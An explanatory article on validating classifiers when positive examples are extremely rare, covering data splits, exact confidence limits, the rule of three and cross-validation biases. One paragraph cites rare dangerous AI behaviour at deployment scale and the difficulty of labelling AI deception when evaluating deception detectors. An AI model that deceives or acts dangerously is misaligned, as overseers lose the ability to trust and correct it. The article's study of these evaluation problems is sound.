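# Validating classifiers for extremely rare targets when positive examples are scarce

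## Rare targets and what validation must show

A classifier is a rule for sorting cases into classes, usually one that a computer has learned from labelled examples. Many classifiers look for something uncommon, such as a fraudulent payment, an undiagnosed disease or a machine that is about to fail. Validating a classifier means finding out how well it will do on new cases. This is routine when examples of the target are plentiful, but when the target is very rare, the developer must decide how to divide the few confirmed examples between training and validation.

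Suppose an investigator has records on twenty confirmed couriers for a terrorist group and on a million people who are not couriers. The classifier cannot learn from any courier she keeps for testing. If she keeps two, the classifier learns from eighteen, but the test has only three possible results: the classifier catches neither, one or both. If she keeps fifteen, the test is far more informative, but the classifier has only five couriers to learn from. An even split leaves ten for each purpose, which is still uncomfortably few for both. The million non-couriers don't make the choice easier, because there are already plenty of them for both training and testing.

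### The basic measures

Suppose an investigator splits the records in half, trains a classifier on one half and runs it on the other. The results fit in a small table.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Others | 5,000 | 495,000 | 500,000 |
| Total | 5,008 | 495,002 | 500,010 |

A *positive* is a case of the target, here a courier, and a *negative* is any other case. The *base rate* is the share of positives in the population on which the investigator will use the classifier. If that population has the same mix of cases as the table, the base rate is 10 in 500,010, or about 1 in 50,000.

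*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of positives that the classifier flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of negatives that it flags (5,000 of 500,000, or 1%). *Precision*, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are positives (8 of 5,008, or about 0.16%), so an officer checking the flagged names would find one courier in every 626.

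Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so they stay the same if positives become more or less common. Precision is calculated from a column, which combines both rows, so it changes. With 1,000 couriers among the 500,000 others, the classifier would flag 800 couriers and still flag 5,000 others, and its precision would be about 14%.

Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is nearly useless here. The classifier in the table is 99.0% accurate, but a rule that flags nobody is 99.998% accurate. Weiss explained in *Mining with Rarity* (2004) that accuracy weights each class by its size, and reported that when the imbalance is extreme, classifiers often fail to find any of the rare class.

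Most classifiers give each case a score and flag the cases above some threshold. The *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Readers often misread it. Pinker (2018), in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, pointed out that when a hospital model reached 0.95 for predicting deaths, this did not mean that a patient it flagged had a 95% chance of dying. Pinker also simulated two groups with overlapping scores and cut the share of positives from 50% to 2.5%. The AUROC stayed at about 0.76, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity, fell from 0.75 to 0.12. In the courier example, even an AUROC of 0.99 would leave the average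 courier ranked below 5,000 non-couriers.

### Training, tuning and testing

In training, an algorithm adjusts the rule until it fits the labelled examples. In tuning, the builder chooses how complicated to make the rule, which features of the records to use, and where to put the threshold. Testing measures how well the finished rule performs on a *held-out test set* of labelled cases that were not used in training or tuning.

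The separation matters because a rule fits chance patterns in its training data along with any real ones. Suppose the records contain 1,000 yes-or-no features, each true of half the population and none related to being a courier. The chance that a given feature is true of all ten training couriers is 1 in 1,024, so about one of the thousand will be true of all ten by luck. A rule that flags everybody with that feature catches every courier in the training data and has an AUROC of 0.75 there. On new cases its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The difference of 0.25 is the *optimism*, the amount by which performance on the training data exceeds performance on new cases. With only five training couriers, about thirty-one of the useless features would be true of all five.

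Tuning can spoil a test set in the same way. Suppose the builder tries twenty versions of a classifier on the same ten test positives, and each version has a true catch rate of 60% of couriers. If the versions make their errors independently, there is about a 61% chance that at least one of them catches nine or ten. Reporting that version's score would overstate its performance, because the high score came from luck. Tuning therefore needs its own positives or some way of sharing them, and setting some aside leaves fewer of the original twenty for training and testing.

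### A low base rate and a low count

A target can be called rare because it makes up a tiny share of the population or because there are only a few labelled examples of it. Weiss (2012), in *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning*, called these relative and absolute rarity, and compared a dataset of 10,000 positives and 1,000,000 negatives with one of 10 positives and 1,000 negatives. The two datasets have the same class proportions but pose very different learning problems.

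Rarity and a shortage of positive examples need not go together. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (Coley, Liao and colleagues, 2023) used mental-health records in which suicide followed only 23 of every 100,000 visits. Because the records covered over 13 million visits, they still contained 3,028 positives, some of them repeat visits by the same person. Weiss's 2004 article describes a set of 937 satellite images, 41 of which showed oil slicks. Positives were about 190 times as common in the images as in the mental-health records, but there were only 41 of them for training a detector.

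When a classifier is used on a population with a low base rate, negatives so outnumber positives that even a small false-positive rate produces far more false positives than true ones, as in the table. New positives are also hard to find, because at 1 in 50,000 an investigator choosing people at random would have to check about 50,000 to find each courier. Builders often balance the training data artificially, by discarding negatives or repeating positives. Weiss cautioned that this may reduce the effects on learning but does not change the underlying imbalance.

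A low count of positives causes problems earlier, in training and testing, and adding negatives does not fix them. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved this for logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. As the dataset grows and the base rate falls towards zero, the standard error of the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁, where n₁ is the number of positives. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many positives, regardless of the number of negatives.

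Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, found the same pattern when testing whether a feature is related to the target. In one simulation they held the number of positives at 100, set their average on the feature a fifth of a standard deviation above that of the negatives, and added negatives until the total rose from 200 cases to 2,000. The power of the test, meaning its chance of detecting the real difference, levelled off well below 1. With unlimited negatives, power at the usual 5% significance level works out at about one half. When positives and negatives grew together, power climbed quickly towards 1.

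A builder can therefore discard most of the negatives before training. Wang's variance formula implies that, when the features have only weak effects, keeping ten negatives for each positive raises the variance of the weights by about 10%, and keeping a hundred raises it by about 1%. The theorem describes the limit of many positives, so it is only a guide for twenty, but it suggests that such a model would learn nearly as much about couriers from 2,000 negatives as from the full million. For testing, the investigator needs far more than 2,000 negatives to measure a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, because a sample that small would most likely produce no false alarms.

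A small set of positives may also lack variety. Weiss gave the example of a medical dataset in which most patients labelled "sick" have a common cold and very few have botulism. A classifier might catch the colds and miss the botulism, and a test set without a botulism patient would not reveal the failure. Labelling errors also do more harm when a kind of positive is rare. In Weiss's 2004 illustration, four mislabelled points did not change what a classifier learned about a common kind of positive, but two were enough to stop it from learning a rare kind at all.

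### Where positives are scarce

Terrorists are rare, and active ones conceal their involvement, so the confirmed examples are mostly people investigators have already caught or identified. The US National Security Agency had only a handful of confirmed examples for its courier detector. Jonas and Harper (2006) argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that following links from two known suspects could have disrupted the September 11 plot. They judged searches for statistical patterns "not well suited to the terrorist discovery problem".

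Doctors seldom see patients with a rare disease and can take years to recognise it. *Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease* (Hersh, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) covers acute hepatic porphyria, a group of metabolic disorders that cause attacks of abdominal pain and nerve damage. About 1 person in 100,000 has both symptoms and a diagnosis, and the diagnosis can come 15 years late.

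Engineers maintain and redesign equipment to prevent failures, which leaves few failures to learn from. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) lists aircraft-system and telecommunications failures among events that make up less than 1% of their datasets. A catastrophe that has never happened has no real positive examples, and the survey describes using simulated data instead.

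Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an AI model may behave well in a small trial and still do something dangerous once it handles billions of requests. Few cases are made public. For example, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the preceding six months. Examples are also hard to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest.

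### Three questions for a validation

Validation must show how many of the targets the classifier will catch, how many false alarms it will raise, and whether the test cases resemble those that will come later. The porphyria project shows how hard all three can be to establish.

Only positive examples can be used to measure how many targets a classifier catches. Hersh and colleagues found 47 patients with the relevant diagnosis code among 205,571 records, and a manual review confirmed 30 of them. Because 30 was too few to divide comfortably into training and test sets, the team used *cross-validation*, which splits the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. They warned that neither cross-validation nor a single training and test split is easy to use meaningfully with so few positives.

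The evidence on false alarms was more plentiful, with over 200,000 other records, but these were *assumed negatives*. The team had not checked them and treated them as negatives because positives are rare. Cross-validation put average precision, which averages over possible thresholds, at 6%. That is 400 times what random selection would achieve, though it still means roughly sixteen false alarms for each true case. An apparent false alarm could have been a success, however, because the project aimed to find undiagnosed patients among the assumed negatives.

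The weakest point was how closely the known patients resembled those the team hoped to find. The 30 known patients had a diagnosis and attended a referral centre, while the patients the team was looking for were undiagnosed. A classifier trained on diagnosed patients can learn the traces that a diagnosis leaves in the record, such as a doctor's suspicion, instead of the signs of the disease. The team removed features of that kind by hand. The mix of cases also differed from that in the general population. The team had deliberately added 5,571 records containing the string "porph", and confirmed cases made up about 15 per 100,000 of the final dataset, compared with about 1 per 100,000 in the general population.

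The team then followed up with patients, which few classifier developers do. They reviewed the 100 highest-ranked assumed negatives and identified 22 people whose symptoms had no other explanation. Seven took a urine test, and none had porphyria. If each of the seven had a 6% chance of having the disease, none would have it about 65% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against the cross-validated figure and does not confirm it. The follow-up also did not measure how many porphyria patients ranked too low to be reviewed.

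Few machine-learning studies of rare diseases even test their models on data from another source. *Detection of primary Sjögren's syndrome in primary care*, a 2022 study of a classifier built on general practitioners' records, cites a review that found such external validation in only 11.8% of studies.

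## How many positives a test needs, and what they cost the training set

The courier classifier caught eight of its ten test couriers, a measured sensitivity of 80%. Its true sensitivity, the share it would catch over a very long run, could be well above or below that. If the classifier catches each courier independently with the same probability p, the number it catches out of n follows the binomial distribution. An investigator can then work out which values of p fit the result.

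### Exact limits for sensitivity

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard method in 1934. Suppose the classifier catches k positives out of n. The lower 95% limit is the value of p at which it would catch k or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the value at which it would catch k or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For eight couriers out of ten, the limits are 44% and 97%. Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses binomial probabilities without approximating them. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time, and often more, so it tends to be a little wide.

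When the classifier catches all n test positives, the upper limit for recall is 100%. If the true recall is p, the chance of catching all n is pⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.025 gives the lower limit, p = 0.025^(1/n).

| Test positives | Lower limit if all caught | Lower limit if one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 19% |
| 7 | 59% | 42% |
| 10 | 69% | 55% |
| 20 | 83% | 75% |
| 30 | 88% | 83% |
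| 100 | 96% | 95% |

A classifier that misses two in five targets could therefore still get a perfect score on seven positives. Dobbin and Simon (2011), in *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers*, used the interval for ten cases, 69% to 100%, to warn researchers against test sets of that size.

A common shortcut for a 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). This is good enough for planning. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 positives, and to within 5 points about 246. But the shortcut fails when the classifier catches every positive, because the standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu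 and Altman (2015) cited a published validation with a single positive that reported an AUROC-type measure of 1.00 (95% interval 1.00 to 1.00), a value they called absurd.

### The rule of three

A similar calculation gives an upper limit on the probability of an event that has not happened yet. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so after n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

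If a classifier catches all of 100 test positives, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on its miss rate. The table implies 3.6% because it leaves 2.5% at each end of the interval, while the rule leaves 5% at one end. The rule is less accurate for very small tests. With ten positives, it gives 30%, while the exact one-sided limit is 26%.

The rule is more useful for false alarms, since negatives are plentiful. An investigator who sees no false alarms among 2,000 negatives can claim only that the false-positive rate is below about 0.15%. To show that it is below 0.01%, she needs 30,000 negatives without a false alarm. The same arithmetic limits claims about an AI system that has never failed in testing, which a later section covers.

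### Positives that come in groups

All these limits assume independent cases, and related positives provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a test set contains thirty hospital visits, three from each of ten patients. If the classifier always catches either all of a patient's visits or none of them, the test set effectively contains ten cases. A perfect score then gives a lower limit of 69%, compared with 88% for thirty independent cases.

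Most real groups fall between these extremes. If each group has m positives and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured sensitivity is 1 + (m−1)ρ times what it would be for independent cases. A correlation of 0.5 among the three visits doubles the variance, so the thirty visits give about the same precision as fifteen independent ones. Repeat visits in Coley and colleagues' suicide records likewise made the effective number of positives lower than the count.

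Computer intrusions are a more extreme case. One attack may leave forty suspicious steps in a network's logs, all made with the same tool. A detector that recognises the tool will flag all forty, but the investigator has learned how it performs on only one attack. She should also keep all forty on the same side of the training/test split. Otherwise, the detector can score well just by recognising an attack from its training data.

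### Splitting twenty couriers

To see how holding out positives for testing affects training, assume that a courier classifier trained on n positives has a true sensitivity of 0.9 − 2/n. This learning curve is invented, but it has a realistic shape, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. The last column of the table is explained below.

| Training couriers | Test couriers | True sensitivity | Standard error of the test | Typical error about the final classifier |
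|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.145 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.775 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.80 | no test | no test |

Moving six couriers from testing to training raises the classifier's true sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.775 but raises the standard error of the estimate from 0.145 to 0.21. Training on all twenty gives the best classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.80, but leaves no couriers for measuring that sensitivity.

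Builders often test a classifier on a split and then retrain it on all the data before using it. The test result then serves as an estimate for the retrained classifier, which nobody has tested. Dobbin and Simon analysed the error in this estimate. It is too low on average, because the tested classifier learned from fewer cases, and it also varies with which cases land in the test set. They added a smaller term for differences between training sets, which the invented curve leaves out. The last column of the table combines the average shortfall with the standard error from the test set, as the square root of the sum of their squares.

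By that measure, the best split is twelve couriers for training and eight for testing. Its advantage is tiny, because any split with ten to fourteen training couriers has a typical error between 0.17 and 0.18. The main obstacle is the shortage of couriers, because even the best split typically leaves the investigator 17 percentage points from the truth.

### What the estimate is for

The best split changes again if the investigator is using the test to choose between two classifiers. She needs to know only which is better, so a shortfall that affects both equally does no harm. Noise is the main problem. Suppose one classifier has a true sensitivity of 70% and the other 60%, and they make their errors independently. On ten test couriers, the worse classifier will catch more than the better one about 24% of the time and the same number about 17% of the time.

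Training two classifiers on less data can also change which one is better. Joseph (2022), in *Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting*, compared four methods of predicting the strength of concrete. One method did best whether Joseph trained on 90% of the data or on half. But Gaussian process regression beat random forests when trained on 90% and lost to them when trained on half. A likely reason for such reversals, which McAlinn and Takanashi (2025) gave in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, is that a more complex model may need more data before it predicts well.

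Deciding whether to deploy a classifier is more demanding, because the investigator must show that it clears some minimum. Suppose an agency requires a lower 95% limit on sensitivity above 50%. With ten test couriers, the classifier must catch at least nine. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 70% will do that only 15% of the time, so an adequate classifier will usually fail. With four test couriers it cannot pass, since even a perfect score gives a lower limit of 40%. For this purpose, an investigator with only twenty couriers probably needs to find more before deciding how to split them.

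Setting a threshold also requires positives. One simple method is to set aside k positives, score them, and flag every new case that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. A new positive is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below all k is 1/(k+1). Four positives therefore give a threshold that catches 80% of new ones on average, and nine give one that catches 90%. The positives left for training determine how good the scores are, and therefore how many false alarms occur at that catch rate.

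This is a basic form of split conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out cases to control how often predictions are wrong. Researchers commonly split their data equally between training and setting the threshold. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that this is not generally the best split. Its analysis relates the sizes of the two parts by a power law, so the best ratio usually changes as the dataset grows.

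### Published rules for the split

Textbook splits such as 80:20 are mostly conventions. Joseph found no consensus in earlier theoretical work, which recommended testing on anywhere from a quarter of the data to nearly all of it. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers were trying to minimise different things.

Joseph's own rule is to split training and test data in the ratio √p : 1, where p is the number of parameters in the model. Joseph derives it by minimising the average square of the measured test error, which increases when the model is poorer or the measurement less certain. If γ is the share of data used for testing, the part of this average that depends on the split is proportional to p/(1−γ) + 1/γ, which is smallest when γ = 1/(√p + 1). The rule gives an even split for a model with one parameter and a 90:10 split for one with 81.

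With sixteen parameters the ratio is 4:1, which would mean training on sixteen couriers and testing on four. But Joseph derived the rule for linear regression, which predicts a quantity such as concrete strength, and assumed a correct model and a large dataset. In simulations the rule held up with as few as ten cases, though only for a model with one parameter. The rule therefore gives little support for estimating sixteen parameters from sixteen couriers.

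*Test Set Sizing for Regularized Models* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion, also for a form of linear regression. Its criterion is how closely the measured test error matches the noise that no model could remove. By that criterion, the best training set grows only as the two-thirds power of the dataset's size. With ten features, about 34% of the cases go to training in a dataset of 1,000, and about 5% in a dataset of a million. Such a split would be reasonable only for a builder who cares more about an accurate measurement than about getting the best possible classifier.

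Dobbin and Simon studied classifiers that sort tissue samples by gene activity, using simulated datasets of 50, 100 and 200 cases and several real ones. Training on two-thirds of the cases was close to optimal when there were at least 100 cases and a classifier trained on all of them would be more than 85% accurate. Smaller datasets generally needed a larger training share, except when the classes were so hard to separate that no classifier could learn much. The best split then put most of the cases into the test set. With 50 cases, a typical best split was 40 for training and 10 for testing. They considered ten too few for a useful test and recommended reusing the cases through resampling, which the next section covers.

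Their results apply to fairly balanced classes. The rarer class made up at least a third of the simulated cases, and they said that an imbalance such as 90:10 would raise issues they had not addressed. For couriers, the investigator has to decide separately how to split the positives and how to split the negatives.

McAlinn and Takanashi argued that no single train-test ratio suits every problem. They scored each split by adding the model's average error to the variance of the measured error, and showed that the best split depends on how much irreducible noise the data contain. A researcher who picks 80:20 by habit is therefore assuming a particular noise level, usually without knowing it. Their upper bound on this variance is four times as high when the errors are asymmetric, as they are for yes-or-no outcomes.

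### Minimum numbers for a validation

Medical statisticians have separate rules for external validation, which means testing a finished model on new patients. This testing takes no positives away from training, so the only question is how many the test needs. These statisticians call positives *events* and the AUROC the c statistic or c-index.

Collins and colleagues tested six published models of heart disease and diabetes risk on samples from the records of over two million British patients. They drew 10,000 samples at each event count they studied, from 5 to 1,000. With 50 events, the average c-index was within 0.1% of its true value, but individual samples still varied a good deal. The 95% intervals did not contain the true value 95% of the time until samples had about 200 events. They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more, and cited a review in which just under half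 of the validation studies had used fewer than 100.

Later researchers treat those numbers as a starting point. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) simulated validating a model for a common outcome. The 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.14 wide on average with 100 events and 100 non-events, and 0.09 wide with 200 of each. The width also depended on the spread of the predicted risks. For a given number of events, rarer outcomes gave somewhat narrower intervals, probably because there were many more non-events.

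The same study found that researchers often need more than 200 events to check calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, illustrated the problem with a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model and simulated samples of 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the measured risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across samples. They recommended choosing an acceptable interval width and calculating the sample size needed to achieve it. The calculation requires the expected base rate, AUROC, calibration and spread of predicted risks, most of which a team with a handful of positives may have to guess.

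When the base rate is low, even a modest number of events requires a very large study. Fanshawe and Fazel warned in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* that the required sample can become prohibitively large, and *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026) shows that it rises steeply as the base rate approaches zero. An investigator sampling at random would have to check about five million people to find 100 couriers.

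### A simulation with rare events

In *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes*, Adhikari, Normand and colleagues (2021) warned that the AUROC can mislead when the target is rare. In *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (*Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, January 2026 volume), Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) tested whether this problem comes from a low base rate or from a low count of positives.

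They took one visit from each of 3,081,420 mental-health patients. The records contained 149 predictors, and a suicide attempt followed 0.92% of the visits. The team kept the real predictors but simulated the outcomes, which let them set the base rate at 0.46%, 0.92% or 1.84%. They drew training sets of five sizes, from 5,000 to 1,000,000 patients, and fitted three kinds of model. They ran the simulation 2,500 times for each combination and compared cross-validated performance with performance on a fresh set of 1.6 million patients.

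The bias in the estimated AUROC depended on the number of events, not their rate, and was near zero from about 1,000 events at all three base rates. Sensitivity followed the same pattern. When random forests flagged the riskiest 10% of patients, 46 events gave a 95% interval 0.319 wide in a sample of 10,000 patients and 0.317 wide in a sample of 5,000 with twice the base rate. With 919 events, the width fell to 0.064. The binomial formula predicts widths of about 0.29 and 0.065, so most of the uncertainty came from the number of positives.

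Estimates of precision, however, depended partly on the base rate as well as on the number of events. The study answers only part of the criticism of the AUROC. With enough positives, a researcher can estimate the AUROC accurately for a rare target, but it can still be misread in the way Pinker described.

The 1,000 events were in the training data, and cross-validation used them for both training and testing, so the figure is not a minimum size for a held-out test set. Collins and colleagues arrived at 100 to 200 events for testing finished models. Minus and colleagues also noted that they had not varied how strongly the predictors were related to the outcome, and that strong predictors might reduce the bias with fewer events.

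The results also include learning curves more realistic than the invented one for couriers. At the lowest base rate, halving the dataset from 460 events to 230 lowered the true AUROC of ordinary logistic regression from 0.843 to 0.809. For ridge regression, a version that penalises large weights, it fell only from 0.841 to 0.836. With just 23 events, ordinary logistic regression was barely better than guessing, at 0.53, while ridge regression still reached 0.82. A builder who uses a method suited to small samples may therefore be able to set aside more positives for testing.

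## Testing on the training positives: cross-validation and the bootstrap

Cross-validation uses every courier for both training and testing, whereas a single split uses each courier for only one. The bootstrap, a related method that trains and tests on random resamples of the data, also uses every courier for both. These methods get more information from twenty couriers than a single split does, but they can also give badly wrong answers.

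### K-fold and stratified cross-validation

In K-fold cross-validation, the investigator divides the data into K parts, called folds. With five folds, each contains four couriers and a fifth of the negatives. She trains a classifier on four of the folds, which contain sixteen couriers, and tests it on the four couriers in the remaining fold. She repeats this for each of the other folds, training a new classifier each time. If the five classifiers catch 3, 4, 2, 3 and 3 of their test couriers, the cross-validated sensitivity is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Finally, she trains a classifier on all twenty couriers and uses that one.

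On the invented learning curve from the previous section, training on sixteen couriers instead of twenty makes the estimate about 0.025 too low on average. But because all twenty couriers serve as test cases, the standard error is only about 0.09. The typical error from both sources is about 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the best single split. Using ten folds would reduce it only slightly, to about 0.09. These figures treat the twenty results as independent, so they slightly understate the error.

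If the investigator assigns cases to ten folds at random, there is about a 79% chance that at least one fold will contain no couriers. She can prevent this by stratifying, which means dividing the couriers and the negatives among the folds separately, so that each fold gets two couriers.

Even with stratified folds, the AUROC is awkward to calculate. One option is to calculate it within each fold and average the results, but a fold without a positive has no AUROC, and a fold with only one gives a very noisy figure. Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019), in *Validating the Validation*, reanalysed a comparison of drug-discovery models that used three folds. In one small dataset, the folds contained 3, 1 and 6 compounds of the scarcer class, and the same method had AUROCs of 0.38, 0.97 and 0.68 respectively. The usual formula could not produce a confidence interval for the fold with only one such compound.

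The other option is to pool the scores from all the folds and calculate one AUROC. This compares every positive with every negative, but many of those comparisons are between scores from different classifiers. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the ranking will partly reflect that difference.

### Leave-one-out and leave-pair-out

Leave-one-out cross-validation puts each case in its own fold. If the investigator has 20 couriers and keeps 2,000 negatives for training, she trains 2,020 classifiers, each on all the cases but one, and uses each to score the case left out. Each courier's score then comes from a classifier trained on the other nineteen. This appeals to builders with very few positives, and the NSA used it with seven couriers. But AUROC can't be computed from a single case, so the investigator has to pool the scores from all 2,020 classifiers.

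Leave-pair-out cross-validation avoids pooling scores from different classifiers, because both scores in each comparison come from the same one. The investigator holds out one courier and one negative, trains on everything else, and checks whether the courier gets the higher score. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which it does, with ties counting as half. The method takes a lot of computing, since 20 couriers and 2,000 negatives make 40,000 pairs, and each pair needs its own classifier.

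Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, compared leave-pair-out and leave-one-out on simulated samples of 30 cases. When the features carried no information, leave-pair-out gave an average AUROC close to the correct 0.5. The leave-one-out average was clearly too low with ten features, although for ridge regression the error disappeared with 1,000 features. Leave-pair-out estimates were still imprecise, and the estimates from both methods varied most when only three of the 30 cases were positive.

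Leave-pair-out also gives no overall ranking of the cases, which the investigator needs to see how sensitivity changes with the threshold. The tournament version holds out every pair, including pairs of two couriers or two negatives, and ranks each case by the number of pairs in which it scores higher. In most of the tests by Montoya Perez and colleagues, this gave nearly the same AUROC as ordinary leave-pair-out.

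### Why leave-one-out can score below chance

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, traced much of the error in leave-one-out to the way the average training label changes with the class of the held-out case. If positives are labelled 1, negatives are labelled 0, and a share μ of the N cases are positive, then holding out a negative leaves all μN positives among the N − 1 training cases, and the average training label is μN/(N − 1). Holding out a positive leaves μN − 1 positives, so the average is (μN − 1)/(N − 1), which is lower by 1/(N − 1).

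With 20 couriers and 80 other people, couriers make up 20/99 of the training data, or 20.2%, when she holds out a non-courier, and 19/99, or 19.2%, when she holds out a courier. If the features are useless and the classifier just predicts this share, every courier gets a score of 19.2% and everyone else gets 20.2%. All the couriers rank below all the others, so the AUROC is 0, although a fair test would give 0.5. A rule that predicts the negative of the share would get an AUROC of 1.

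Many real classifiers pull their predictions towards the average. Austin and colleagues generated random features and labels, for which the AUROC should average 0.5. Under leave-one-out, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, averaged 0.48 because they pulled their predictions less strongly towards the average.

Adding negatives does not solve the problem. With 2,000 negatives, holding out a courier lowers the training average by only about 1 in 2,000, but the average itself is only about 1%. Logistic regression works with log-odds, and on that scale the drop is about ln(20/19), or 0.05, however many negatives there are. This hardly affects a strong classifier, whose scores for couriers and non-couriers differ by far more than that, but it may make a weak one appear worse than guessing.

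The bias also interferes with tuning. Heavily penalised models keep their predictions closest to the average, so leave-one-out underrates them most. On random data, the heaviest penalties gave an AUROC of 0 and the lightest gave 0.48. A builder who tunes with leave-one-out will therefore tend to choose too light a penalty, even though heavy penalties are often most useful when positives are few.

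Austin and colleagues proposed removing one more training case, chosen at random from the class opposite to the held-out case. If the investigator holds out a courier, she also drops a non-courier, and vice versa. The training set in the example then always contains 19 couriers and 79 others, so the proportion of couriers never changes. This brought logistic regression back to about 0.5 on random data. The drawback is small, because the classifiers that score held-out couriers lose only one extra negative.

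On 49 public datasets, each cut to 50 cases, the fix raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. In four analyses based on published medical studies, where the classifiers were already fairly good, it raised the AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.021. Stratified K-fold also avoids the bias if every fold has exactly the same mix of classes. This is possible with twenty couriers and 2,000 negatives, which divide evenly into five or ten folds, but would not be with nineteen couriers.

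### Low variance alongside bias

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, showed that statisticians are generally wrong in their common warning that leave-one-out has a high variance because its training sets are nearly identical. They divided the variance of a cross-validated estimate into sampling variance, which comes from which cases happen to be in the sample, and split noise, which comes from how those cases are divided into folds.

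Leave-one-out has no split noise, since there is only one way to leave out each case in turn. For measures that average over single cases, such as the squared error of predicted probabilities, it has the lowest variance of any K-fold scheme in large samples, as long as sampling variance does not rise with the size of the training set. O'Connell and Speiser constructed examples in which it rises, but they consider this unusual. The overlap between training sets makes the test results correlated, but the main part of what this contributes to the variance is the same for any number of folds.

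For the AUROC, leave-pair-out replaces leave-one-out because it compares every positive with every negative. Five-fold cross-validation, with the AUROC averaged over folds, compares each courier only with the 400 negatives in its own fold. It therefore covers 8,000 of the 40,000 pairs, and ten-fold covers 4,000. The split noise from the missing pairs increases with the number of folds and with the rarity of the positives. In simulations by O'Connell and Speiser, five folds gave a less variable AUROC than ten at every sample size tested, from 250 to 1,000 cases. Leave-pair-out requires 40,000 classifiers. An investigator who cannot train that many can divide the couriers into five groups and the negatives into five groups, then hold out each of the 25 combinations in turn, which covers every pair with 25 classifiers.

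These results are consistent with the bias in leave-one-out, because variance measures how much an estimate moves around its own average, and that average can be wrong. A classifier that always predicts its training average has a pooled leave-one-out AUROC of 0 on every dataset, so the estimate has no variance but is always 0.5 too low. The theorem about the AUROC does not cover this case because it applies only to comparisons between scores from the same classifier. An investigator can therefore use leave-one-out for a measure that averages over single cases and leave-pair-out for the AUROC. The rankings of the schemes are large-sample results, so they are only a guide for twenty couriers.

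### Whose performance cross-validation estimates

Suppose a thousand agencies each have records on a different set of twenty couriers from the same population, and each trains a classifier in the same way. Some will get better classifiers than others because of which couriers they happen to have. An agency about to use its classifier wants to know how well that one performs, but cross-validation gives a better estimate of the average performance of all thousand than of any particular one.

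Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error once the features of the training cases are fixed. If two datasets had the same features but different outcomes, an investigator could swap their cross-validation results and estimate each model's error equally well. The same holds for bootstrap estimates, and for a single split if the investigator then retrains the model on all the data.

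The proof does not extend to every kind of classifier, but other researchers had already noticed that cross-validation reveals little about the particular model. The difference becomes negligible when cases greatly outnumber features, which is rarely true with twenty couriers and hundreds of facts about each. Reps, Ryan and Rijnbeek (2021) also pointed out, in *Does prognostic model development and internal validation design matter with big data?*, that cross-validation never tests the final model on new data. To learn whether her training sample happened to produce a good classifier, the investigator needs to test it on couriers that she did not use to train it.

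### The missing margin of error

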